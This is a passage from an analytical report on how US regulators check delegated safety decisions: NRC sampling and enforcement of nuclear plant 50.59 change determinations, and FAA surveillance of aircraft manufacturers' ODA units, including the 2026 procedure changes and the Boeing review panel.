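Findings fell from 26 to 6 in 2017. In December 2016, the NRC had halved the inspection from two weeks to one and moved permanent modifications to another procedure. Someone on the staff had formally objected to the revision, but the agency issued it without further changes. In a call in September 2018, representatives of Regions III and IV blamed the drop on the shorter inspection, saying it was difficult to inspect effectively in one week. They asked the NRC to allow enough time for screenings, evaluations and modifications in whatever procedure came next.

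The figures give this explanation some support. Hours fell by 56 per cent and samples by 41 per cent, so inspectors spent about a quarter less time on each sample. At the average rate of the previous four years, 461 samples would have produced about 14 findings. In Region II, inspectors still spent 5.9 hours on each sample, more than in any other region, and the finding rate was almost as high in 2017 as in 2016.

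But when modifications moved to another procedure, any findings about them moved too, which would have lowered the 2017 count even if inspectors had kept their second week. In earlier years, extra time did not clearly produce more findings. Region III spent 8.6 hours per sample in 2014 and 5.4 in 2015, but its finding rate hardly changed. There were also only six findings in 2017. The regional rates imply that four came from Region II and none from Region I, so a few more elsewhere would have changed the results noticeably. Lost time probably explains part of the fall, but these data are not enough to determine how much.

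The regions had differed widely before the cut. In 2013, inspectors recorded findings in 5.8 per cent of samples in Region III and 0.3 per cent in Region I. Plants in one region probably did not make nearly 20 times as many mistakes. NRC staff wrote in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the disparity between regions in green findings of all kinds peaked in 2013. The agency responded with guidance and training on the threshold for recording a finding, and the differences between regions shrank. Much of the earlier gap therefore probably came from differences in inspectors' standards.

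### What a sample of 18 can detect

Suppose that a share *p* of a plant's determinations are wrong and inspectors pick *n* of them at random. The chance that any one pick is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one wrong determination is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 3 per cent of determinations are wrong, a sample of 18 has a 42 per cent chance of including one. If 1 per cent are wrong, the chance is 17 per cent. Reading the maximum of 37 raises these figures to 68 and 31 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching an error when 1 per cent are wrong, inspectors would need to read about 300 determinations. At five hours each, this would take about 1,500 hours at each plant.

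A clean inspection is weak evidence that a plant's determinations are sound. A single reactor generates about 1,440 determinations in three years. If 3 per cent of them were wrong, about 43 would be bad, and inspectors who read 18 at random would miss all of the bad ones more than half the time.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every mistake they read. If they recognise only half, the effective error rate halves and the 42 per cent chance drops to 24 per cent. More time and better training can therefore improve detection without a larger sample.

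The sample is much more informative about the whole industry. If 1 per cent of determinations are wrong, a random sample of 461 nationwide has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one wrong determination. The NRC could learn from such a sample that plants were making mistakes, but not which uninspected files contained them.

### How choosing by risk changes the odds

NRC inspectors did not pick at random, so their chance of catching an error depends on where the errors are. Suppose that 100 of the plant's 1,440 determinations concern complex changes, and that 10 of those are wrong, along with 5 of the other 1,340. The overall error rate is about 1 per cent, and a random sample of 18 would again have a 17 per cent chance of catching an error. If inspectors take all 18 from the complex group, the chance rises to about 85 per cent. But if all 15 errors are among the changes that look simple,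 inspectors who sample only complex changes will catch none.

Selecting changes by risk is a sensible use of inspectors' limited time, because complex changes can go wrong in more ways and an error in one is more likely to be dangerous. But inspectors start from the plant's own description of each change, so a change whose risk engineers underrated will look like one of the 1,340. Asking the resident inspectors for suggestions helps, since they may have noticed the work being done. A licensee can also guess which changes a team will choose and take the most care over those. That is good for the important changes, but it gives staff little reason to fear a check on routine ones.

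### Why the finding rate is not the error rate

The overall finding rate of 2.8 per cent does not measure how often plants decide wrongly. Inspectors looked for changes where a mistake was likely or would have serious consequences, and if they chose well, mistakes were more common among those changes than among the rest. However, inspectors will have missed some mistakes, and they record a finding only if they judge the problem to be more than minor, both of which lower the rate. The count also mixes several kinds of fault. A finding might mean that a change needed an amendment, that staff never wrote a required evaluation, or, before 2017, that something was wrong with the modification itself.

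These effects work in opposite directions, and it is unclear from the NRC's figures which is stronger. The uncertainty is large in absolute terms. The 2017 rate would mean about 640 wrong determinations out of 49,000 a year, and the 2015 rate about 2,100.

A small random sample alongside the risk-based one would give a real estimate of the error rate for screenings. The 2015 figures imply about 100 reactors, so three random screenings per reactor in each three-year round would total about 300. If inspectors read them carefully and found no errors, the NRC could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. This would take about 15 hours per reactor. None of the NRC's procedures for these inspections has included such a sample.

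### Guidance and training for inspectors

Inspectors are more likely to recognise a bad determination if they know the rule well. The NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed inspectors and other staff in all four regions for its 2016 audit and found problems with guidance and training.

Besides the vagueness of "more than minimal", staff complained that the industry guidance, NEI 96-07, was convoluted and had too few examples of violations, which made it especially hard for newer inspectors. The Nuclear Energy Institute had published a user's guide to it, but the NRC had not reviewed that guide and barred inspectors from using it to judge compliance. Several staff members also said the agency had not made clear when a 50.59 problem was more than minor or how to rate its severity. Two inspectors could therefore agree that a screening was wrong, yet only one might record a finding.

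The NRC was already working on that last problem, but it had left out the branch responsible for the 50.59 process. Two internal studies had not reached that branch either. One, a draft, reportedly concluded that 50.59 inspectors lacked effective training. The other, a 2015 self-assessment by Region I, recommended better guidance and more training. In most years, Region I had the lowest finding rate of the four regions.

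Some inspectors with more than ten years' experience said they had received no formal 50.59 training since their initial qualification. One region had built its own seminar and invited inspectors from elsewhere, but a staff member who worked on it said they did not have the resources to do anything similar again. The branch in charge had asked for a one-hour course and a 16-hour workshop. In April 2016 the agency introduced an online refresher of one or two hours in response to lessons from the steam generator replacement at the San Onofre plant. Staff then disagreed about whether inspectors would have to repeat it.

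The auditors recommended managing the process in a more structured way and giving inspectors recurring training, and NRC managers agreed. The auditors did not test how often inspectors misjudged a determination, so the audit shows conditions in which errors are likely but not how many errors inspectors made.

Unfortunately, the cut in inspection took effect in January 2017, three months after headquarters was due to stop reading the change summaries.

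### From 18 determinations to an optional review

In October 2022 the NRC merged 71111.17T into a larger inspection, 71111.21M, in which a team examined many kinds of engineering work at each site every four years. Under the last version, the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), six people spent about 420 hours on at least 15 samples: seven 50.59 evaluations or screenings, five systems or pieces of equipment, two modifications and one lesson from operating experience.

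For a modification, a team with this range could read the 50.59 determination, examine the tests that followed installation and inspect the equipment itself. Inspectors also compared the updated safety analysis report with the previous version. These checks made inspectors more likely to notice a change whose file was in order but whose effects staff had misunderstood. The tradeoff was a much smaller sample, down from a minimum of six determinations a year to fewer than two.

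The engineering inspection that replaced it has no minimum for 50.59 reviews. The NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) contains the new procedure, 71111.21T, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Two or three inspectors spend 175 to 210 hours at each site every three years. An NRC branch chief chooses which of the older procedures the inspectors will draw on. 50.59 reviews are one of many options, at an estimated five hours each.

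The table below shows how the minimum has changed. The last two columns apply the formula to one inspection, as if inspectors chose at random.

| Procedure | Interval | Minimum 50.59 determinations | Hours | Chance of catching an error if 3% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71111.02 (2006), one-reactor site | 2 years | 15, including 5 evaluations | 25–33 | 37% | 14% |
| 71111.17T (from January 2017) | 3 years | 18 | 86–106 | 42% | 17% |
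| 71111.21M (from July 2025) | 4 years | 7 | About 420 for all subjects | 19% | 7% |
| 71111.21T (from July 2026) | 3 years | None | 175–210 for all subjects | 3% with one review | 1% with one review |

The new procedure includes five sample plans of 175 hours each. Three of them set aside five hours for a single 50.59 review. The other two, on failures of emergency diesel generators and on fire protection, set aside no time for one. These plans are only illustrations. A branch chief worried about a plant's change determinations could spend the whole inspection on them, which would be enough time for about 35 reviews. Inspectors who examine a modification may also read its 50.59 file. They can still ask the plant for a list of every applicability review, screening and evaluation from the past four years, and could draw a larger sample from it.

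The same reform abolished the separate procedure under which resident inspectors reviewed plant modifications each year. The NRC moved parts of it into three other procedures, including the one for the new engineering inspection.

### The NRC's reasons and the objections

NRC staff proposed these changes in February 2026 in SECY-26-0014, a paper to the commissioners. They were responding to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to identify improvements to its oversight and inspection programmes, and to a May 2025 executive order that directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff said that engineering inspections took an average of 280 hours a year at each site, and that the large teams were hard to schedule and strained both the agency and the plants. Some of the narrower inspections were returning to subjects that earlier teams had covered.

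They argued mainly that plants had become safer while inspection hours had barely changed. Over 25 years, the annual number of events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage fell by about 60 per cent. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. The average number of findings above green per year was about 70 per cent lower after 2015 than before.

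These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence about change determinations. A wrongly screened change can reduce a safety margin for years without causing a shutdown or any other event. The 50.59 inspection results are more relevant and give the NRC's case some support, since inspectors spent almost 20,000 hours in five years and found nothing above the lowest severity. But even if the 3,376 samples had been random, finding no serious errors would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with about 40 serious errors a year nationwide. The true ceiling may be lower, because inspectors favoured risky changes, or higher, if they failed to recognise some serious errors.

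Staff themselves listed drawbacks. Without large teams and deep reviews of a plant's design, inspectors might miss some hidden problems, and the NRC might be slower to notice early signs of declining performance. Greater freedom in choosing samples could also lead regions to inspect differently from one another, a problem already seen in the 50.59 results.

NRC staff proposed a 175-hour inspection every year. On 25 March 2026, the commissioners approved the inspection but ordered it every three years (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). In the NRC staff slides *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy put the result at about 58 hours a year for each site, which is almost four-fifths below the earlier average of 280.

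Wright supported the longer interval and attributed the idea to the chairman (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The other three commissioners wanted to begin with annual inspections. Weaver accepted that better plant performance justified less inspection, but proposed annual inspections for two years, focused on each site's recent engineering work, before moving to one every three years (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

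Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, called an annual engineering inspection essential and objected that the NRC was replacing a programme begun in 2023 before it had properly reviewed the results. Crowell also expected that upcoming rule changes might make inspections of plant modifications more important. The July 2026 proposal to give licensees more room under 50.59 supports this expectation. If plants can approve more changes themselves, fewer decisions will go to the NRC beforehand, and the NRC will see the others only if an inspector reads them later.

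Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, objected to measuring an inspection's worth by its findings. Marzano argued that most engineering findings are of very low significance because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, not equipment that has failed. The benefit comes later, when an accident starts and the equipment has to work. This is a good reason not to dismiss the 94 findings as trivial, but it cannot settle how many hours of inspection are enough, since the same argument would support almost any number.

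The commissioners also raised the threshold for recording a finding. For safety equipment, inspectors will generally record one only if the problem actually affected the equipment's performance, for example by making it inoperable. A loss of margin that leaves the equipment operable will count as minor. The plant must still correct it, but it will not appear as a finding in a public inspection report. The NRC's Region III office, which had the highest 50.59 finding rate in 2013 and 2014, did not concur in the staff paper.

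The new threshold could remove many 50.59 problems from the public record, because a plant can break the rule with a change that works well. It may not remove all of them, since the NRC handles some 50.59 violations through a separate enforcement process. Either way, a fall in findings after 2026 will not show that plants are making better decisions, and the new counts will not be directly comparable with those from 2013 to 2017.

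The NRC had planned to review the old engineering programme after January 2027 but cancelled that review. It will instead review the new programme in about July 2028, 24 months after its start. If the regions spread their visits evenly over the three-year cycle, a third of the sites will not have had an inspection by then.

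## Auditing the organisation that makes the decisions

Nuclear inspectors judge a plant's change determinations by reading some of them. The FAA puts more effort into judging the company that makes the decisions. In this approach, called systems oversight, the regulator reviews few individual decisions and checks whether the unit making them has sound procedures, competent people and enough independence to refuse an approval. If it does, the regulator assumes that most of its decisions are sound.

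One flaw in a unit's procedures or training can cause many wrong decisions, and an audit may find it faster than sampling would. Suppose a company forgets to train its unit members on a new fire-resistance standard, which makes 20 of its next 2,000 approvals wrong. An inspector who reads 18 approvals at random has about a 17 per cent chance of picking any of the 20. An auditor who compares the training records with a list of new standards could find the gap in an afternoon, and the company could then recheck every approval that relied on the standard.

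The FAA also has little choice. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the inspector general of the FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, reported that the FAA had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors for more than 1,600 manufacturers, about 80 of which were ODA holders. It also reported that one aircraft manufacturer made about 90 per cent of the design approvals for its own aircraft. In 2025 the FAA still gave efficiency as a reason for relying on organisations instead of many individually appointed people, according to *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from the aviation trade association NATA.

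### How the FAA supervised companies until 2025

Each ODA holder has an FAA team of engineers and inspectors. Until October 2025, these teams worked under Order 8100.15B, last amended in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2016). Some of their work came before any approval. They approved the company's procedures manual and most changes to it, and for many design projects they read a notification letter and decided which approvals the FAA would make itself.

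Two regular checks came afterwards. Every year, the team filled in a supervision record, a checklist of 18 items. Every two years, a team of FAA staff audited the company and asked three questions:

- Are the company's procedures adequate?
- Has the unit followed them?
- Are the unit's technical decisions acceptable?

Because of the third question, the FAA's specialists had to look at some of the engineering as well as carry out systems oversight. But under the order, they were to assess individual unit members only as a way of assessing the organisation, since supervising those members was the company's job.

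Under the order, if a unit approved something unsafe, the FAA team also had to tell the company immediately and consider an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to correct a fault in aircraft already in service. The company normally had 30 days to explain the cause, say whether the problem was isolated or systemic, and propose a remedy.

### What auditors found in 2015

The DOT auditors examined six companies, including Boeing, Gulfstream and General Electric, and the FAA offices that supervised them. They picked five at random from 46 manufacturers and added the sixth to cover aircraft engines.

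The FAA's two-yearly audits at five companies in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 produced 123 findings. About half were minor paperwork errors. One company put its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official name. Another left informal notes in a project folder, and resolving the matter with the FAA took more than a year. Such findings are correct, and careless paperwork can be a sign of careless engineering, but they take up time that FAA staff could spend on the engineering.

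Of 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six teams, 70 did not complete their required inspections in fiscal year 2014. Confusion about the requirement explains at least part of this. FAA policy officials said every team member had to complete at least one checklist item a year, while the teams thought one inspection for each technical specialty was enough. The 2016 edition of the order states that each member must complete at least one supervision record a year.

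The teams also had no guidance on how many unit members to review. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 unit members at manufacturing sites and reviewed the work of nine in a year, partly because of limited resources and travel. The auditors' statistician advised a sample of almost 60, which would estimate the share of unit members doing acceptable work to within 10 percentage points, at 90 per cent confidence. With a sample of nine, the margin could be as wide as 27 points.

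The largest gap was at suppliers. The six companies had 411 unit members working at other firms that made parts for them, 101 of those abroad. FAA staff reviewed 16, all in the United States and all from the same company. Four other companies had a combined 154 unit members at suppliers, and the FAA reviewed none of them. At one supplier that built fuselages, the FAA team conducted no ODA oversight of the unit members that year.

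The FAA had information that could have helped it target its oversight better. Companies had to audit their own units and send the FAA the results. The DOT Office of Inspector General found employees' concerns about undue pressure in four of the self-audits it read. Such pressure could lead people to rush safety-critical work to meet a schedule. FAA offices were supposed to review the self-audits for trends, but some did so more thoroughly than others. Only one of the six offices used data to plan its inspections, and it had just begun doing so.

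The auditors wanted the FAA to spend less time on individual projects and more on company systems, but also to review larger samples of unit members. These demands are compatible because an auditor learns whether a training procedure works by examining what trained people do, however good the procedure looks in a manual. The FAA agreed with most of the recommendations but asked to reword the one on sampling so that the agency would instead provide guidance on "the level of review". The auditors replied that this did not fully meet their intent.

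In response to the recommendation on systems-based criteria and tools for finding risk, the FAA promised a revised order by March 2017. It issued *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), Order 8100.15C, on 1 October 2025, eight and a half years after that date.

### Surveillance under Order 8100.15C

The new order ends the fixed annual record and the two-yearly audit. FAA teams instead spread their checks over a surveillance window of one to four years, as the FAA (2025) explained in questions and answers for its staff and for companies.

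| | Until October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular checks | Supervision record every year, team audit every two years | Ongoing surveillance over a window of one to four years |
| What the FAA examines | 18 checklist items; in the audit, procedures, compliance and technical decisions | Eight elements of the company's system, plus how well it performs each authorised function |
| Minimum amount | Every applicable checklist item each year | At least one check a year for each function and technical discipline, with more for large units and uncorrected problems |
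| Site visits by FAA engineers | At least one a year | Optional |
| Types of finding | Six | Three, plus suggestions that require no action |

The eight elements are the procedures manual, records, unit members, training, internal audits, corrective action, continuing requirements and authorised functions.

An FAA team sets the window by following the FAA's *Risk Based Decision Making Process for Minimum ODA Holder Surveillance Activities*. The team first places the company in one of two groups according to how much its approvals could affect aviation. For example, a company that certifies aircraft designs goes into the higher-impact group. The team then answers twelve questions about the company's performance. Each answer earns between 1 and 5 points, which the team multiplies by the question's weight. A perfect score is 140.

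In the higher-impact group, a score above 112 gives a three-year window, a score of 56 to 112 gives two years, and a lower score gives one year. The corresponding windows in the lower-impact group are four years, three years and one year. A new ODA holder starts with a two-year window.

The weights determine what a bad answer costs:

| Question | Points lost for the worst answer |
|---|---|
| Do managers understand ODA requirements and provide resources? | 20 |
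| Has workload harmed the unit's performance? | 16 |
| Has the unit's staff changed a lot? | 12 |
| How many corrective action plans did the FAA reject? | 12 |
| Are unit members free from interference? | 8 |
| Does the company use all its authorised functions? | 8 |
| Do internal audits check compliance? | 8 |
| Did the company evaluate every unit member each year? | 8 |
| How many corrective actions failed the FAA's verification? | 8 |
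| Are its submissions to the FAA good? | 4 |
| Has the FAA traced an unsafe condition to the unit's work? | 4 |
| How many known problems has it not begun to correct? | 4 |

A company could fail the question on interference, have an unsafe condition traced to its unit and do no internal compliance audits, and still score 120, enough for the longest window, if everything else were perfect. A company loses more points for staff changes of more than 15 per cent than for interference.

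A company that fails the question on interference should not qualify for the longest window, because interference makes all the unit's other results less trustworthy. The weighting may matter less than it seems, since a company that pressures its unit members will probably do badly on other questions too. The FAA team can also add surveillance whenever it sees a problem, and the FAA can deal with interference through enforcement, whatever the score. The FAA based the weights on its experience with the programme and can change them without revising the order.

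The team next decides how many checks to make. For each function, it considers how severe a failure would be, how many problems remain uncorrected and how many unit members do the work. Multiplying the number of unit members by 10 to 40 per cent makes the minimum larger for big units. In one of the FAA's worked examples, 25 unit members issue replacement airworthiness certificates. FAA staff and the company have recorded ten problems in their work, two of them systemic, but the company has implemented corrections for all ten. The function therefore counts as having no problems, and its minimum is 10 per cent of 25, rounded up to three checks over two years.

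The count includes faults that companies find in their own audits, so ignoring corrected problems avoids penalising a company that looked hard and fixed what it found. But a group that made ten mistakes in one period is more likely than most to make more in the next, and three checks may be too few to show whether the corrections worked.

For nearly 400 unit members doing one function, the multiplier would require between about 40 and 160 checks per window. With a three-year window, the low end is about 13 a year, which would barely improve on the nine that the DOT auditors criticised in 2015, although an FAA team could do more than the minimum.

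It is too early for results. Companies had a year from October 2025 to submit revised manuals, and FAA teams have until about the end of 2026 to approve them. No three-year window that began under the order can end before late 2028. Outsiders will also find it hard to follow progress because the FAA plans and records the checks in software that only its staff can use.

### Pressure on unit members

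A unit member who refuses an approval may delay a delivery worth millions of dollars to their employer. That pressure can affect decisions even if nobody gives an improper order. For example, an engineer may know that the last colleague to hold up a delivery got a worse assignment afterwards.

This kind of pressure is especially damaging in a delegated system because a unit member who gives in to it can still produce a complete file, with the right signature, the data attached and the correct procedure followed. A reviewer who reads only the file will see an approval much like any other, unless the engineering is also visibly wrong.

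Congress prohibited interference with unit members in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX drew attention to how much certification work the FAA had delegated to Boeing. Order 8100.15C incorporates the ban. It also allows unit members to speak to the FAA directly, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*. At companies with delegated authority over whole aircraft designs, the FAA approves unit members and assigns them FAA advisors.

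The Act also required an FAA expert panel to examine companies with such authority over large passenger aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews at six sites. It published its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024.

Boeing had more than 1,000 people in its unit and had reorganised its management to protect them from interference and retaliation. The panel agreed that this reduced the opportunities for both, but some remained, particularly through pay and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Some unit members said that their leaders treated them differently, or gave them new assignments they had not asked for, after someone raised a concern about interference.

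Part of the reorganisation had mostly not been put into practice. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with their new ones. The company's written procedures also still described the old structure. An auditor who checked only the new organisation chart would have missed this.

Boeing's self-audits had a similar weakness. The company had to evaluate its engineering unit members every year, and it let their company supervisors take part. A supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career, and who might want a design approved, could therefore help judge whether that engineer was approving designs properly. The FAA expert panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing these supervisors from the evaluations.

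Boeing could not show whether its protections worked, and it provided no measurements when the panel asked for them. Similarly, in its wider safety programme, it counted how many employees had completed training but did not measure what they had learned. Its written safety procedures reflected international and FAA frameworks, but many employees could not explain the programme's purpose or their part in it.

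Some of the pressure came through the FAA. FAA staff told the panel that in some cases FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA team and the unit member, without consulting either. Protecting unit members from their employer does little good if the employer can appeal to a more sympathetic FAA manager.

The panel's evidence shows that the conditions for retaliation existed, but not how often it happened. The evidence came mainly from interviews, and the report usually refers to "some" unit members without giving numbers. The panel also had no mandate to investigate particular accidents, so it did not try to trace an unsafe approval to pressure on the person who signed it. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

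A company survey from May 2024 suggests that the pressure extended beyond the unit. Only 47 per cent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards, according to a staff memo by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). Some of the other 53 per cent may have given a neutral answer, so they did not necessarily all think that standards had fallen. An inspector reading approval files would be unlikely to learn about this pressure.

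Auditors need to talk to unit members away from their managers. They could also ask how often unit members refuse an approval and what happened to those who refused, including whether they later received smaller raises than their colleagues. A count of reported interference is harder to interpret, because zero reports in a year could mean either that there was no interference or that people were afraid to report it.

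The FAA's new question on interference covers some of this. Its examples include whether unit members have enough authority and independence, whether they are free of conflicting duties, and whether the company handles reports of interference properly. The examples also include attendance at interference training and timely corrective action, which are much easier to document. A team short of time may rely on those two, but a company can do well on both while its unit members keep quiet.

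### Audits of the FAA since 2024

The DOT Inspector General returned to the FAA's oversight of Boeing in October 2024, focusing on 737 and 787 production. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that the FAA carried out more than its minimum number of audits at the factories and at Boeing's suppliers between 2021 and 2023. Problems persisted, and the Inspector General's auditors questioned whether the FAA's audits could establish that Boeing was complying with the rules.

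In 2015, many FAA staff had not carried out the minimum number of ODA inspections. By 2024 the FAA was exceeding its minimum for production audits, but still could not give much assurance. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), an aviation news report, the FAA did not use data to decide where to audit and had not designed its audits to assess a factory comprehensively. Shepardson (2024), in *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'*, quoted the inspector general's view that the process was "not comprehensive enough" to identify key problems. More audits of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

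The auditors also found that the FAA had no criteria for returning delegated authority to Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee noted in a letter that the FAA had earlier withdrawn the company's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft because of production problems. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design, so they are the last check before delivery.

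In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all of these aircraft, according to AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety efforts* (2026). The decision followed an eight-month review of the company's production and quality systems (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). Boeing also paid a $3.1 million fine for 737 production and safety violations, but the payment was not disclosed at first (Ryan, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, 2026).

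In November 2026 the Inspector General opened another audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). If the auditors again count how many unit members the FAA reviews at suppliers, their figure could be compared with the 16 out of 411 in 2015.

### Can a sound system approve an unsafe change?

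An organisation with sound procedures can still approve an unsafe change. Suppose a unit member approves a lighter bracket for a pump near an aircraft engine. The unit member is qualified, fully trained and uses the stress analysis method in the company's manual. A colleague checks the work, and neither is rushed. But both rely on vibration measurements from an older engine. The new engine shakes the bracket harder, and two years later brackets begin to crack.

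An auditor who looked only at the system would probably have found nothing wrong. The procedures appeared adequate, the staff followed them, and the people who signed had the authority to sign. To notice the mistake, someone had to ask where the vibration figures came from, and a structures engineer is much more likely to ask that than an audit specialist.

The system could still be sound even though it did not require staff to confirm that old test data suited a new engine. An experienced auditor might notice the missing step, but after almost any mistake, somebody can think of a procedure that would have prevented it. If a sound system must include every such procedure, no real company has one, and an auditor cannot apply the standard beforehand.

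Good units also make isolated mistakes. A unit that issues 10,000 approvals a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong will issue 10 wrong approvals a year. An audit of its training, staffing and procedures cannot identify those 10, and improving the system further may cost more than having specialists check the riskiest approvals.

The FAA's new order keeps some checks of this kind. Besides the elements of the system, FAA teams must examine how unit members perform each authorised function. But for a small unit with no uncorrected problems, the minimum could be one structures check a year, which would be unlikely to cover the bracket. The end of compulsory site visits might make no difference in this case, because an engineer could question the vibration figures from a desk. It would matter more if technicians had mounted the bracket wrongly for a test, or if unit members would say something in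 person that they would not write in an email.

The company's records of service difficulties offer another chance to catch the problem, but passengers will have been flying with the brackets for two years by the time the first one cracks. The company should then look for others that rely on the same measurements.

An organisation can also make sound decisions under a poor system. The company that used its marketing name on a technical document broke a rule, but the error did not make its aircraft less safe. An auditor who treats every such lapse as evidence of danger will judge a unit too harshly.

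Checks of individual decisions can show whether an audit has judged a unit correctly. If an audit rates a unit as sound, but a specialist then re-reads 20 of the unit's approvals and finds three seriously wrong, the auditors have missed something. The FAA should find out what they missed before it gives that company a longer window.

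## Sanctions when a firm's decision was wrong

Suppose a nuclear plant lets a containment isolation valve close more slowly than its safety analysis assumes, and its staff decide in a screening that the change needs no full evaluation. A year later an inspector reads the screening and concludes that the change needed a licence amendment. The valve has worked throughout, and no accident has tested it.

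The plant committed two separate faults when it made a change without the approval it needed and failed to write an evaluation. Either fault can occur alone, since staff might write a careful evaluation but reach the wrong answer, or skip the evaluation of a change that turns out to need no approval. If an engineer also told the inspector that the closing time had not changed, the plant would have given the NRC false information.

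The NRC can punish all three faults even if the slower valve proves safe. Its *Enforcement Policy* (NRC, 2020) treats them as violations that may affect the agency's ability to oversee plants. The NRC relies on complete and accurate records to monitor compliance, so even an accidental failure to report matters. A plant that makes an unapproved change also takes away the agency's chance to object. If the NRC punished only harmful changes, two plants that made the same change could receive different penalties because only one had an accident.

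The agency accepts, however, that breaking a procedural rule does not in itself make the underlying problem dangerous. To judge how serious such a violation is, it considers the possible consequences, whether the violation influenced a regulatory decision, how senior the people involved were and why they broke the rule.

### The NRC's two routes

The NRC deals with violations at power reactors in two ways. In the first, staff rate an inspection finding as green, white, yellow or red according to its safety significance. The colour helps determine how closely the NRC watches the plant afterwards, and the plant does not normally pay a fine.

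The second route is traditional enforcement, in which the NRC gives the violation a severity level and can impose a fine. It uses this route for violations that caused actual harm, were wilful, or may have impeded its oversight. According to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, the commissioners placed failures to obtain approval under 50.59 in the impeded-oversight group in 1999, when they were designing the colour system.

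| Severity level | Actual or possible consequences | 50.59 examples in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | None |
| II | Significant | None |
| III | Moderate | A change made without required approval, with consequences rated white, yellow or red; an evaluation that relied on an outdated safety analysis report, with the same result |
| IV | Little or none, but more than minor | A 50.59 violation with consequences rated green |
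| Minor | Less than level IV | None, but the plant must still correct the problem |

The examples are from the 2020 edition of the policy. The NRC (2026) revised the policy on 27 February 2026, and its summary of the changes does not mention the 50.59 examples. The NRC removed the verbal descriptions of the colours, such as "low-to-moderate" for white, because staff planned to call white findings "low" and yellow ones "moderate". Some staff objected that people might then ask why a finding of low significance deserved serious enforcement action.

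The NRC uses traditional enforcement for a missed approval because the plant bypassed the regulator, but it sets the severity level mainly by the colour, which reflects what the change did to the plant. If the slower valve rates green, the violation will normally be level IV, even if the change clearly needed an amendment.

The NRC can rate false information at level III if the truth would probably have led the agency to reconsider its position or make substantial further inquiries. A false statement about an unapproved change to a harmless valve could therefore bring a heavier sanction than the change itself. Wilful violations, which include both deliberate breaches and careless disregard, also typically rate level III or higher. They always go through traditional enforcement, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*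 (2026).

The staff proposal behind the 2026 revision extended this reasoning to other violations that impede oversight. If a senior person at the licensee was involved and the NRC would likely have decided differently without the violation, staff would typically assign at least level III. If the decision would likely have been the same, they would assign level IV. One commenter objected that "likely" was too vague a basis for serious enforcement and suggested a probability analysis for technical matters, but the staff kept the word because the facts of each case differ. The commenter had a point, since the NRC would have to guess how it would have answered an application it never received. But the likely effect on the NRC's decision is a better measure of the offence than the colour, because the plant's fault was to keep the agency from making that decision.

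The NRC can also use both routes for one event. Suppose a worker deliberately skips part of a maintenance job and a safety pump stops working. Staff would give the deliberate act a severity level and the broken pump a colour. Industry commenters called this double counting, since the plant could face both a fine and closer oversight. The staff replied that existing agency guidance allowed it and that the size of a fine should not affect the colour. This is a good answer when the two ratings measure different things, but it is weaker for a missed 50.59 approval, where a white rating can lead to closer oversight and also raise the violation to level III.

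In 2016, several NRC employees told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the guidance on this "dual path" needed to be clearer. For a low-level problem, the choice of path probably made little difference to the plant. The NRC normally treats both green findings and level IV violations as non-cited violations, which it describes in the inspection report without requiring a reply. For a violation to qualify, a plant with an approved corrective action programme must enter the problem in it and restore compliance within a reasonable time. Normally, the violation must also not be wilful. On the traditional route, it must not be a repeat that the NRC discovered after the plant failed to fix the cause. All the findings from 2013 to 2017 were at these low levels, so probably few, if any, led to a fine.

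For more serious violations, the NRC issues a notice, and the plant must normally explain the cause, the corrective steps and when it will comply fully. The agency considers a fine for every violation at levels I to III. The maximum in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. The NRC can also bar a person who deliberately broke the rules from licensed work, normally for up to five years, which may deter an engineer from falsifying an evaluation more than a fine on the company would.

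### What happens to the change

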